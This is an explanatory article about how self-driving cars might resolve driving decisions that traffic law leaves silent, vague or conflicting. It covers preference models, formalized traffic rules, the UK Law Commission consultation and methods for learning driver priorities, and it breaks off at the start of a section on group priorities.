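# How self-driving cars can follow driver priorities and community guidelines where traffic law is silent

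## Decisions that traffic law leaves to the car

A self-driving car has to obey traffic law, but the law does not settle every driving decision. Some situations have no rule. Some rules use terms such as "safe distance" or "due care", which take judgement to apply on a particular road, and sometimes two rules conflict. A traffic-law gap is a driving decision that the law leaves open in any of these ways. Human drivers fill these gaps according to habit, courtesy and how rushed they feel, while a self-driving car's software fills them as its engineers or training data have determined.

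Since the mid-2010s, some AI researchers have proposed a more deliberate way of making these decisions, which is to give the machine an explicit preference model, a formal description of which outcomes are better than others. For a car, one part of the model comes from the person it serves and another from the community whose roads it uses. Software can then calculate how far the two parts disagree and limit how far the person's wishes can move the car's behavior from what the community expects.

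### How a car arrives at a trajectory

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the conventional design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning supply raw data. A localisation module works out where the car is on a map. A perception module identifies the vehicles, people and drivable surface around the car, and a prediction module forecasts where the vehicles and people will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

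On an ordinary stretch of road, many trajectories avoid a collision and break no law, so the planner needs a way to rank them. A conventional planner uses a formula that gives each trajectory penalties for its faults, and it looks for the trajectory with the lowest total. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the usual factors as distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision. An engineer who sets how heavily discomfort counts against a longer route has ranked outcomes, even if no one thought of it that way.

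Many newer systems replace the chain with end-to-end driving, in which developers train one network, or several linked ones, as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or directly into steering and acceleration. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many systems with this label keep a good deal of internal structure. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training in two stages. The network first imitates recorded human driving, then goes through reinforcement learning, where it earns reward for results such as wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. Nobody has to write down a list of priorities, but the network picks up the "implicit conventions" of the recorded drivers, in how they merge, yield and position themselves in their lane, and somebody still has to choose what earns reward.

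The ordering is easier to see in planners that compare candidate trajectories. Recent end-to-end networks produce a set of trajectories, whereas early ones produced only one, which, as *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes, left nothing to assess it against. In the simplest version, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes, a scorer grades every trajectory in a fixed set on measures such as closeness to human driving, safety or compliance with traffic rules, and the car follows the one with the highest grade.

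Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published a point scale for driving faults. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a research benchmark in which trained raters graded three possible five-second trajectories for each of a set of difficult moments from real driving logs. Every trajectory started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and they could deduct more when several faults coincided. Taken literally, the scale penalizes a breach of traffic law as much as a near miss, and as much as one needless braking plus one pointless lane change. People could reasonably disagree with both equivalences.

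One entrant in the benchmark, a model called Poutine, used the raters' score as its training reward and finished with 7.99 points. Another, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path and finished with 7.56. Xu and colleagues think the reward is the main reason for the difference, though the two models also had different training data, which may explain part of it.

### Law, community guidelines and driver priorities

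*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) gives the example of a person who may want to drive home as fast as possible, though laws and social norms both limit how they can drive. It helps to keep these two sources of guidance separate in the ordering.

Traffic law consists of the rules the state enforces and the courts' interpretation of them. A community guideline is a shared expectation about driving that is not part of traffic law, such as who gives way where parked cars narrow the street or how much room to give a cyclist. Driver priorities are what a driver wants from a trip, such as speed, comfort or caution. A guideline applies to every car on the road, but priorities differ between cars, and the same person's may change from day to day.

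Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found much the same division when they interviewed 18 specialists, twelve from universities and six from industry, about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), they sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason and noted whose reasons they were. They traced obedience to traffic rules mainly to lawmakers, courtesy and respect for local custom to other road users and the local community, and comfort and a quick trip largely to the occupant.

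One of the specialists remarked that cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States may care equally about avoiding harm and still behave differently at pedestrian crossings. That is a good example of what a guideline adds, since the values are the same in both places and only the custom differs. Another gave a warning. Where local people routinely ignore the rules at roundabouts, an automated car should keep to the law anyway. On this view a guideline works in the room that the law leaves and gives no licence to break a clear rule. (The 18 were experts talking about communities, of course, which is weaker evidence of what any community wants than asking the community.)

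"Driver" here means the person whose car or ride it is, even when the software does all the driving. In a privately owned car, that is whoever is using it. With the supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the driver enters a destination, starts the system and watches the road, ready to take over at once, and remains responsible throughout. In a robotaxi, the driver is the passenger who ordered the ride. The company that runs the fleet is not the driver, and neither was the safety monitor who sat in the passenger seat when Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025. The company has its own interests in how the car behaves, and considerable power over it, but those interests are not driver priorities.

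### Passing a cyclist

Most of the difficulty appears in an ordinary situation, when a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road where passing is legal. New York's section 1122-a, as given in Counsel Stack's *Overtaking a bicycle* (2026), requires a vehicle to pass on the left "at a safe distance until safely clear thereof" and gives no figure. A local code on eCode360 requires at least three feet but exempts roads with clearly marked bicycle lanes.

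A car can pass a cyclist now or hold back and pass later, and either way it can leave a wide or narrow gap and go slowly or briskly. That makes eight ways of dealing with one cyclist, and as long as the narrow gap still counts as safe, the wording of the traffic code does not determine which one the car should use.

Someone late for work would probably want the car to pass a cyclist now and briskly, while someone with a nervous passenger might want it to wait. The neighbourhood may expect every car to leave a wide gap and drive slowly. The cyclist presumably wants room, but may not want the car to stay behind for long. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which cyclists with a car behind them for an extended period sped up and left less room at the side, which Suryana and colleagues take as a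 sign of discomfort.

The same researchers simulated a similar situation, in which a cyclist rode at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car had four candidate trajectories: pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. The researchers scored each trajectory for how well it served a policymaker who cared about lane discipline, a driver who cared about time and a cyclist who cared about safety and comfort. When all three counted equally, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other trajectories scored highest under other weights. The researchers wrote the scoring formulas themselves, so the results don't show that cars should pass cyclists closely. They do show that the highest-scoring trajectory can depend on how these priorities are weighted, even when the road conditions are the same.

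Unlike the road in the New York example, theirs had a double solid yellow line, which forbids overtaking, so the car had to either break a clear rule or crawl. The interview study by Suryana and colleagues used a similar road. Only one expert, the one with a background in automated vehicle law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, while several others thought it should cross the line. Whether a car may ever break a clear rule is a harder question than how it should use the discretion that "safe distance" already gives it.

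Stating the priorities can change what software does in such a case. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) showed a scene with a cyclist to vision-language models, which take in both images and text, once with no guidance and once with a list of human reasons to consider. The list moved the models' decisions closer to what experts had recommended. The effect was stronger for some circumstances than for others, so listing reasons does not guarantee that a model will weigh them all.

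There are several reasons to give passing distance more attention than the trolley problem, in which a vehicle that cannot stop has to hit one person or another. The first is that such choices are rare, although they have dominated public discussion of self-driving cars. Xu and colleagues used an automatic filter to search 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut that to roughly 0.03%. In the benchmark Waymo built from scenes this rare, the largest groups are intersections, animals or debris on the road, and encounters with pedestrians. None of the named categories is a choice between victims.

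Traffic law may give more guidance in emergencies than in routine driving. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports the view of Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer who worked on the question with Ford. Gerdes considers a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane when the alternative to hitting it is to swerve into oncoming traffic. He holds that the answer already lies in the duties drivers owe one another under traffic law and its interpretation by courts. If he is right, the law leaves little open in the kind of emergency philosophers like to discuss, but it still doesn't settle how much room a car should leave in an ordinary pass.

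A person decides how to pass each cyclist individually, but a manufacturer has to settle the trade-off for all its vehicles at once, as the Delft interview study points out. If the software allows an impatient squeeze, the whole fleet can repeat what would be a single lapse by a human driver. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) cites official figures of 1,166 cyclists killed and about 50,000 injured in US traffic in 2023, with a disproportionate share of the severe injuries and deaths coming from vehicles that passed from behind.

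### Where the idea came from

The proposal to treat such choices as formal preferences grew out of research on group decisions. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered people and machines that have to reach decisions together. The standard method collects each member's preferences and combines them by something like a voting rule. Because this method can produce a result that everybody likes but that is wrong or unsafe, the researchers wanted to build ethical principles and safety constraints into it. The project was supported by a $275,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*.

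Their account of how rules fail fits traffic law closely. They argue that following rules strictly can produce an unacceptable outcome, and that rules can also be unhelpfully "silent" because nobody foresaw the circumstances. Aristotle's remedy was equity, the virtue that lets a judge correct or supplement the law when it fails. Gaps in traffic law call for the same remedy, with the car's planner in the role of the judge. They leave open how to supply equity, but one possibility they raise is to model the ethical principles as if they were the preferences of one more, imaginary member of the group.

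Rossi argued in a 2016 talk, *Moral Preferences*, that this might work because preferences and moral codes both rank actions from better to worse, so perhaps one formalism can represent both. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) built on the economist Amartya Sen's description of morality as a judgement among preferences. They suggested that if a moral code can rank whole preference orderings, one could measure how far any person's ordering is from the moral one. By then the project had chosen self-driving cars as one of its two test scenarios, and Rossi (2017), in slides on the project, asked for principles close enough to implementation for manufacturers to adopt.

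*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) describes a procedure for checking whether a person's preferences are close enough to ethical principles to act on. It represents both as CP-nets, which are compact sets of "if this, I prefer that" statements, and computes the distance between them. In the experiments, decisions that conformed to the principles were not significantly worse by the person's own preferences. This is encouraging, but the procedure is for decisions in general rather than driving in particular, and such a result depends on how far apart the preferences and principles are at the start.

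*Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) argues for keeping the two models separate, even though they share a notation, so that different parties can supply them and a designer can decide afterwards how to combine them. A driver could then supply one model and a community the other. The paper mostly discusses ethical principles, however, and a community's driving customs are not automatically ethical, as the roundabout example showed. The formalism can represent either, so substituting customs for ethical principles will not show up in the mathematics.

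Somebody has to choose which priorities and guidelines a car follows where the law is silent. Rossi and Mattei left this as an open challenge in a section titled "Who Decides the Ethical Boundary?" It has since become a dispute over how much say drivers, manufacturers and the public should have. They observed that cultures may disagree about what is ethical, that principles change over time, and that a system already in use would need some way to change with the people around it. They wanted consumer associations, civil society groups and policymakers to help engineers answer the question.

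## Finding where traffic law is silent, vague or in conflict

Researchers can find gaps in a traffic code by translating it into a formal language, running the translation on driving scenarios, and listing every case in which it gives no answer, needs a judgement or gives conflicting answers. Reading the code is less reliable because people fill in missing meaning without noticing. For example, few people who read that they should wait for a safe gap in traffic ask how many seconds that is, but a computer can't apply the rule without an answer.

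Traffic law doesn't determine what a car should do when no rule covers the situation, or when several quite different trajectories satisfy every rule. Suppose two automated cars meet on a street with room for only one. Human drivers would settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights. In 2019 the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, suggested looking for additions to the Highway Code, Britain's guide to the rules of the road, to cover conflicts between automated vehicles of the kind that human drivers now resolve informally.

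Applying a traffic code takes judgement when a rule plainly applies but one of its terms has no measurable definition. Lawyers call such a rule open-textured. For example, Rule 171 of the Highway Code has this instruction for drivers who have stopped at a stop sign: "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off." Software cannot apply this rule until someone defines "safe gap".

A traffic code leaves a conflict unresolved when two of its rules require different things and no other rule sets which takes priority. Most conflicts are resolved within the code. For example, Dutch law forbids drivers to block a junction and also requires them to obey a police officer, who may order a car to stop in the middle of one, but another article gives the officer's instructions priority. Dutch law had no such article for drivers making special manoeuvres such as pulling out or changing lanes.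 One rule required them to give way to everybody, while the general priority rules might give them priority. The Dutch Supreme Court resolved this conflict in 2002 by deciding that the driver making the special manoeuvre must give way.

A case on the list may be a mistake in translating the law into logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) describes a method for this translation, with a set of rules for dual carriageways. Running those rules on a public dataset exposed errors in how the researchers had defined their terms. Someone also has to know the right answer for each case. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a test of the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in which the researcher Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios and asked experts to interpret them.

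### Translating a rule and its exception

Traffic rules depend on order and timing. For example, a driver has to stop before the line and stay there until the light changes. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold at which moments, with operators that mean "always", "at some later moment", "at some earlier moment", "at the next moment" and "until". Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to each operator, so that a rule can require a car to stay still for three seconds. Software can check a trajectory one time step at a time to see whether a formula holds.

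In 2023 Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, translated the German rule on red lights this way. The rule draws on several provisions, which they condensed into one sentence: a vehicle at an intersection with a red light must stop before the stop line. They then broke the sentence into predicates, which are statements about the scene that are true or false at any moment, and joined them with logical connectives. With simplified names, the result is:

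ALWAYS ( (at intersection AND light is red) → (stop line just ahead AND stopped) )

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well". Each predicate also needs a definition in measurements, because no sensor reports that a car has "stopped". Manas and Paschke chose their own thresholds. They counted a car as stopped when its speed was within 0.1 metres per second of zero, and the stop line as just ahead when it was in the car's lane and no more than one metre away. A car that stops 1.5 metres short of the line fails their test, though few people would call that a violation.

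The next step was the exception. German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic make drivers give way to emergency vehicles that are using their lights or siren, even if this means crossing the line on red. Manas and Paschke added the exception as an alternative on the right-hand side:

ALWAYS ( (at intersection AND light is red) → ( (stop line just ahead AND stopped) OR (priority vehicle behind AND crosses stop line) ) )

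For brevity, the paper leaves out a predicate for the siren and lights, so the exception as written also applies when the ambulance behind has them off.

A subtler problem is that the "OR" permits the car to make way for an emergency vehicle but doesn't require it to, while Manas and Paschke read the law as requiring it. They edited a recorded scenario so that the car stayed at the line and the emergency vehicle ran into it, and they treated this as a violation. Yet the formula holds, because a car standing at the line satisfies the first alternative. Making this a duty would need a separate formula that requires the car to cross within a set number of seconds when an emergency vehicle is behind it, and someone would have to choose that number.

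The experiment covered only two exceptions. In the second, a car has a green light but must stop for a pedestrian on the crossing. Each exception had one compliant and one non-compliant version. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 40 metres in that time. Manas and Paschke suggest running the check only when an event requires it, such as an emergency vehicle appearing.

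Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the field, illustrate the same method with a rule that most drivers will have wanted to break at some point. The base layer is "do not cross a solid line". An exception layer on top of it allows a car to cross the line to get past a stalled vehicle, if it does so with caution. On the pattern of the red-light rule, this would become:

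ALWAYS ( crosses solid line → (stalled vehicle ahead AND proceeds with caution) )

When a car crosses the line, the software checks whether the conditions of the exception hold and records the crossing as justified or not. More layers of exceptions can be added in the same way. The exception makes a rigid rule more sensible, but it also requires definitions of "stalled" and "caution". For example, a delivery van that has stood still for ten seconds may have broken down or may be waiting to turn.

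Translating the law into a formula also helps distinguish a gap in the law from a clear answer that people dislike. An exception for stalled vehicles would not let the car in the Delft simulation cross the double solid line, because the cyclist ahead is moving, so the formula clearly requires the car to stay behind.

### The Highway Code as a program

A traffic lawyer would have trouble checking formulas like these. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) uses a more readable notation, Logical English, for the Highway Code's rules on junctions (rules 170 to 183). Logical English is a restricted form of English that software can convert into Prolog, a programming language built on if-then rules. The aim is a single text that people can read and cars can execute, so that the same code of conduct applies to both.

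They connected the rules to a simulation with three roads and two intersections, one with a traffic light and the other with stop signs. Before a simulated vehicle enters an intersection, it queries the rules to check whether it has permission. Monitors, which stand in for cameras or police, watch a stretch of road and log potential violations, such as a vehicle moving through a red light. A second program, the validator, checks whether the vehicle had permission. An ambulance that runs the light commits a "mitigated" violation, and an ordinary car commits a "punishable" one. Separating the two steps keeps the monitor simple, because it only has to detect the light and the vehicle's movement, while the validator, which has more information, handles the exceptions.

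Translating the Highway Code into Logical English showed where it stops giving instructions that a machine can follow. The words MUST and MUST NOT mark duties based on statute. Most of the other rules describe how a good driver behaves, in phrases such as "take extra care". Rule 171 contains both kinds. The duty to stop behind the line was fairly easy to translate, but the instruction to wait for a safe gap depends on knowledge that is not in the rule. Sartor and colleagues conclude that a usable version may need additional rules that spell out common sense.

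The researchers' simulation assumes that the sensors are always right, and they leave open-textured terms to future work. They also don't list or count the gaps they found, so the project is better evidence that the method can work than of how many gaps the Highway Code contains.

### Turning vague terms into numbers

A survey by Manas and colleagues collects several ways to put a number on a vague term. One is to use court decisions, as a group led by Maierhofer did for the German requirement to keep a "sufficient distance" from the car in front. The group worked with legal experts to turn the requirement into a formula, also using the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. That rule gives 50 metres at 100 km/h and 1.8 seconds of travel at any speed, slightly less than the two seconds the survey gives as a typical threshold.

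Another way is to measure what drivers do. Yu and colleagues analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a car typically has to move before it interferes with others. This resembles how courts judge what is reasonable, but it turns common practice into a standard, whether or not the practice is good. A third way is to look at how the law is enforced. McLachlan and colleagues built a 5% tolerance into speed limits because drivers are rarely penalized for small excesses, so the software treats a 30 mph limit as 31.5 mph.

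In their survey, Manas and colleagues conclude that formal logic allows rigorous checking but is often not enough by itself, because of the ambiguities and exceptions on real roads. They expect that it will increasingly need to be combined with learning from data. They also note that most projects cover only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving, and that encoding a whole code and keeping it current would be daunting. Large language models could read the legal text directly, but they may invent rules or misread exceptions, and nobody can yet formally verify their interpretations.

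### Why following the rules is not enough

Even if someone encoded every rule, the car might still fail to comply with the law. Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, gave several reasons for this in a 2017 study of Dutch traffic law, which *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* cites.

Traffic codes contain general clauses as well as specific rules. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behavior that endangers or impedes traffic. It applies where no specific rule does, and it can override a specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous. The Dutch code is therefore rarely silent in the strict sense, but it can be vague about what counts as danger or impediment.

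California has a similar clause, which police applied to one of Google's self-driving cars. For safety, Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit. Police stopped it when it was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. Although it was well within the speed limit, they held that it was breaking a rule against driving so slowly as to impede normal traffic.

Liability law adds demands that written traffic rules don't include. In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist has to pay for the damage unless the accident was beyond anyone's reasonable control, which courts seldom accept. Drivers have to anticipate other people's mistakes, especially children's. One Dutch court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. If a self-driving car does not allow for unlit cyclists and hits one,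 its owner could be liable even if the car followed every written rule.

Prakken also pointed out that people accept some illegal driving, such as going slightly over the limit in a line of cars doing the same. He therefore thought traffic rules should guide a car's behavior but not be the only thing that governs it. His view goes further than the Delft expert's warning about roundabouts.

He still thought formal logic was useful, because most Dutch traffic rules were concrete and existing logics could handle their exceptions and priorities well. A formal version of the law would be useful even for a car that learned to drive from examples, since engineers would need something to check the car against. He was more pessimistic about open-textured terms. He found Dutch court cases too few and too inconsistent for a car to learn what these terms mean. He preferred that government and industry,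 perhaps with insurers, agree on standards for how cars should behave.

### Pavements, speed limits and pedestrians

Agreement may be hard to reach. In their November 2018 consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked the public about three awkward cases. The Law Commission counted 178 responses from insurers, developers, charities, lawyers and private individuals, and about 120 to 125 of them dealt with each case. The respondents chose to reply, so the numbers do not measure public opinion, but their arguments are useful.

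The commissions first asked whether a car should be able to mount the pavement, and for what purpose. Of 124 respondents, 70 would expressly allow this to let an emergency vehicle pass, 64 to avoid a collision and 46 to keep traffic moving. Many supporters argued that an automated car should have the same options as a human driver. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said that people already accept a hierarchy of rules, in which a driver may swerve onto an empty pavement to avoid a child. Opponents doubted that mounting the pavement would help. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, wrote that swerving would very rarely be the best course on a 30 mph street, and that a ban would reassure pedestrians. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, said that automated cars should never mount the pavement.

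The second case was whether a car might exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that the police allow, commonly 10% plus 2 mph. On a 30 mph road this comes to 35 mph, well above the 5% that McLachlan and colleagues used. The 123 respondents split about evenly. Those in favor said that speeding up could avoid some collisions and that driving more slowly than other traffic is risky. The Crown Prosecution Service replied that the tolerance concerns enforcement and does not give anyone permission to speed. Professor Phil Goodwin added that it exists to allow for inaccurate speedometers and lapses of attention, neither of which should affect an automated car. The RAC, a motoring organisation, separately polled 2,201 motorists. Of these, 68% would let the car speed to maintain traffic flow and 85% would let it do so for safety, though pedestrians might have answered differently. The International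 Underwriting Association was open to speeding in some circumstances, but never at the user's request, which would limit the driver priorities a car could follow.

The third question was whether a car could ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move might be hurt. About 60 of 125 respondents were strongly against it, and about 30 made a case for it, mostly with restrictions. Several opponents were shocked by the question, and disability groups asked what would happen to people who could not see the car or get out of its way. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, gave the strongest argument for allowing it. He wrote that if people learn a car will always stop, they will step in front of it every time and it will never get anywhere, so it needs to pose a small but credible threat. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, suggested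 separating edging forward from risking contact, since a car can creep forward to encourage people to give way and still be programmed never to touch them.

The three cases pose different kinds of problem. When a car might mount the pavement, a rule that protects pedestrians conflicts with the need to avoid a crash or let an ambulance through. Whether a car may edge forward depends on how much risk counts as careful driving. The speed limit is a precise number, but respondents disagreed about whether the law leaves a gap. Half treated police tolerance as part of the rule and half did not. A logic program cannot settle that disagreement, because programmers have to decide which version of the rule to encode.

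The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission did not decide the three cases in their joint analysis of the responses. They thought it impossible to write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to automated cars, possibly modelled on a working group in Singapore with an independent chair. The forum could produce guidance on vague terms, make developers' interpretations more consistent, and explain to the public when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement. The UK passed a statute on automated vehicles in 2024.

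### Does filling a gap make new law?

Legislators often leave a term vague on purpose. "Safe distance" lets a court consider the rain, the load on the lorry in front and many other things that nobody could list in advance. Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, which everyone understands to mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic. A car that took the words literally would drive right against the kerb. On this view, an engineer who replaces "safe distance" with 1.8 seconds is making a new rule that no legislature has voted on, rather than working out what the law means.

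There is much truth in this. Driverless Futures, a social science project that responded to the consultation, made a similar point about how much space cars should leave for cyclists and other vulnerable road users. It accepted that an automated system needs a numerical distance, adjusted for circumstances, but said that choosing the numbers would be neither objective nor value-free, and the commissions agreed.

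A car cannot leave the term vague. At a stop sign it must either pull out or wait, and either choice implies a threshold for what counts as a safe gap. A network that learned from human drivers has such a threshold even if nobody writes it down, but an unwritten threshold is harder to find and criticize.

Prakken's work suggests a further reply, that a car needs only a policy that complies with a legal term, not a complete definition of the term. If a car always waits for a gap that any court would call safe, its engineers have not decided whether a shorter gap would also be lawful, and courts remain free to rule that it would. This works well as long as caution has few drawbacks, but a very cautious policy can itself impede traffic, as the Google car shows.

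When thousands of cars follow a number, it is also harder to describe it as just one company's policy. Transport Systems Catapult warned that any tolerance above the speed limit would effectively become the new limit, as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive. A following distance set in software could become the norm in the same way. The objection therefore gives little reason to leave vague terms out of the software, but it is a strong reason not to let engineers choose the numbers alone.

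## Learning the driver's priorities

Some of the numbers that traffic law leaves open can come from the driver. People disagree about whether drivers should have this influence, but a manufacturer that allows it has to find out what each driver wants. It can offer a menu of settings, learn from recordings of the person's driving, or show the person pairs of trajectories and ask which is better.

A menu takes a driver seconds to use, but the manufacturer decides the options and what each one does. The other two methods estimate the driver's priorities in more detail, usually as weights in a reward function, a formula that multiplies each feature of a trajectory by a weight and adds up the results. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven features, including distance from the lane center, distance to other cars, speed and a preference for the right-hand lane. A driver who cares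 mostly about arriving early would have a large weight on speed.

### Learning from how a person drives

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a driver's priorities from recordings of their driving, so the driver only has to drive. The software assumes that the driver was maximizing some unknown reward and searches for reward weights that would make the recorded driving the best choice.

Many rewards explain the same driving, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. A driver who stays well behind a lorry may fear a crash, dislike hard braking or be in no hurry. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every trajectory is then equally good. Researchers therefore add a requirement, for example that the car's average speed and following distance should match the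 person's. This doesn't help much when the same choices satisfy several priorities. If the quickest route is usually also the smoothest, choosing it reveals little about whether the driver cared about speed or smoothness.

Recordings also contain only what the person chose. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from them may separate the best behavior from everything else without ranking the rest correctly. That matters because a planner often has to pick the least bad of several trajectories the driver would never have chosen.

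### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Even if software could copy a person's driving style perfectly, that person might not want to be driven that way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile track themselves. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car repeated parts of the track in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the recordings.

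The researchers used measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns to score how defensive each style was. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four driving tasks.

They mostly didn't realize this. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student watched a replay of their own lane change and thought the car had left more room than they would have.

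The study had only 15 students, and their preference for caution was statistically significant in just two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast, and stopping at a light before a left turn. In a third task, several students had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and the average preference was for a more aggressive style than their own. The main test also treated each student's answers in different tasks as separate data points, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the car brake.

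A later survey of 352 people had a similar result. Respondents described their own speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then how a self-driving car should handle each. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. The sample is far larger, but respondents described their driving from memory, and the students in the simulator had been bad at recognizing their own driving. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that many people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, but they don't establish how much more cautiously, or whether this holds on every kind of road.

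### Learning from comparisons

Asking people to compare trajectories avoids this problem, because they can judge driving that differs from their own. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced the approach for driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They reasoned that people find some manoeuvres hard to demonstrate, and find it even harder to give a trajectory a numerical score, but can usually say which of two trajectories they prefer.

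A simplified example of passing a cyclist shows how the answers narrow down the weights. Suppose only two features matter, time saved and room left for the cyclist, each scored from 0 to 1. The weight on time is *w*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the weight on room is 1 − *w*, so *w* is the only unknown.

The software first offers a quick pass that scores 0.8 for time and 0.2 for room, and a roomy pass with those scores reversed. The quick pass is worth 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) and the roomy one 0.2*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is 0.5, so a driver who picks the roomy pass must have a *w* below 0.5. Two more questions work the same way:

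| Question | Quicker pass (time, room) | Roomier pass (time, room) | Equal when *w* is | Driver picks | *w* must lie between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | Roomier | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.25 | Quicker | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.375 | Roomier | 0.25 and 0.375 |

After three answers, only an eighth of the original range remains. For this driver, saving time counts between a third and three fifths as much as leaving room.

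A fourth question with its tipping point at 0.6 would add nothing, because the earlier answers already settle it. Sadigh and colleagues' software therefore composes each question to rule out as much of the remaining range as it can. With several weights, the range becomes a region in a space of several dimensions, and each answer removes part of it. In simulated driving, this method found the right weights faster than versions that didn't choose their questions or couldn't compose new ones. The researchers then tested it with real people.

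People also answer inconsistently, so practical software treats weights that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of ruling them out. A common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues use. In this model, a choice is more predictable when the two options' scores are further apart. With the scores in the example multiplied by ten, a driver whose true *w* is 0.3 would pick the roomier pass 92% of the time in question 1 but only 65% of the time in question 3. The questions that would narrow the range most can therefore be the ones people answer least reliably.

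The method is also slow when there are many weights, since an either-or answer gives at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) proposed combining comparisons with recorded driving. In the cyclist example, the car could use recordings to estimate which part of the range is more likely before asking its first question. If Basu and colleagues are right, though, that estimate will often be too aggressive, and the driver's answers will have to correct it.

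Asking more questions can't reveal a priority that the formula leaves out. If the features don't include how hard the car brakes, the software will treat the answers of a driver who hates hard braking as noise or attribute them to something else. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* by having a neural network learn an extra feature from each person's answers. With this feature, the model predicted people's choices better than with the hand-written features alone and gave different results for each user, but a feature inside a neural network is harder to name and inspect than a hand-written one such as "distance to other cars".

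A clear traffic rule should stay outside the part of the formula that the driver can change. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a driving simulation that doesn't model traffic rules explicitly but has a feature for deviation from the maximum allowed speed. With a suitable weight, this feature can act somewhat like a speed limit. But if the weight comes from the driver's answers, a driver who keeps choosing the faster trajectory teaches the car to put less emphasis on the limit.

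### Learning the priorities of groups

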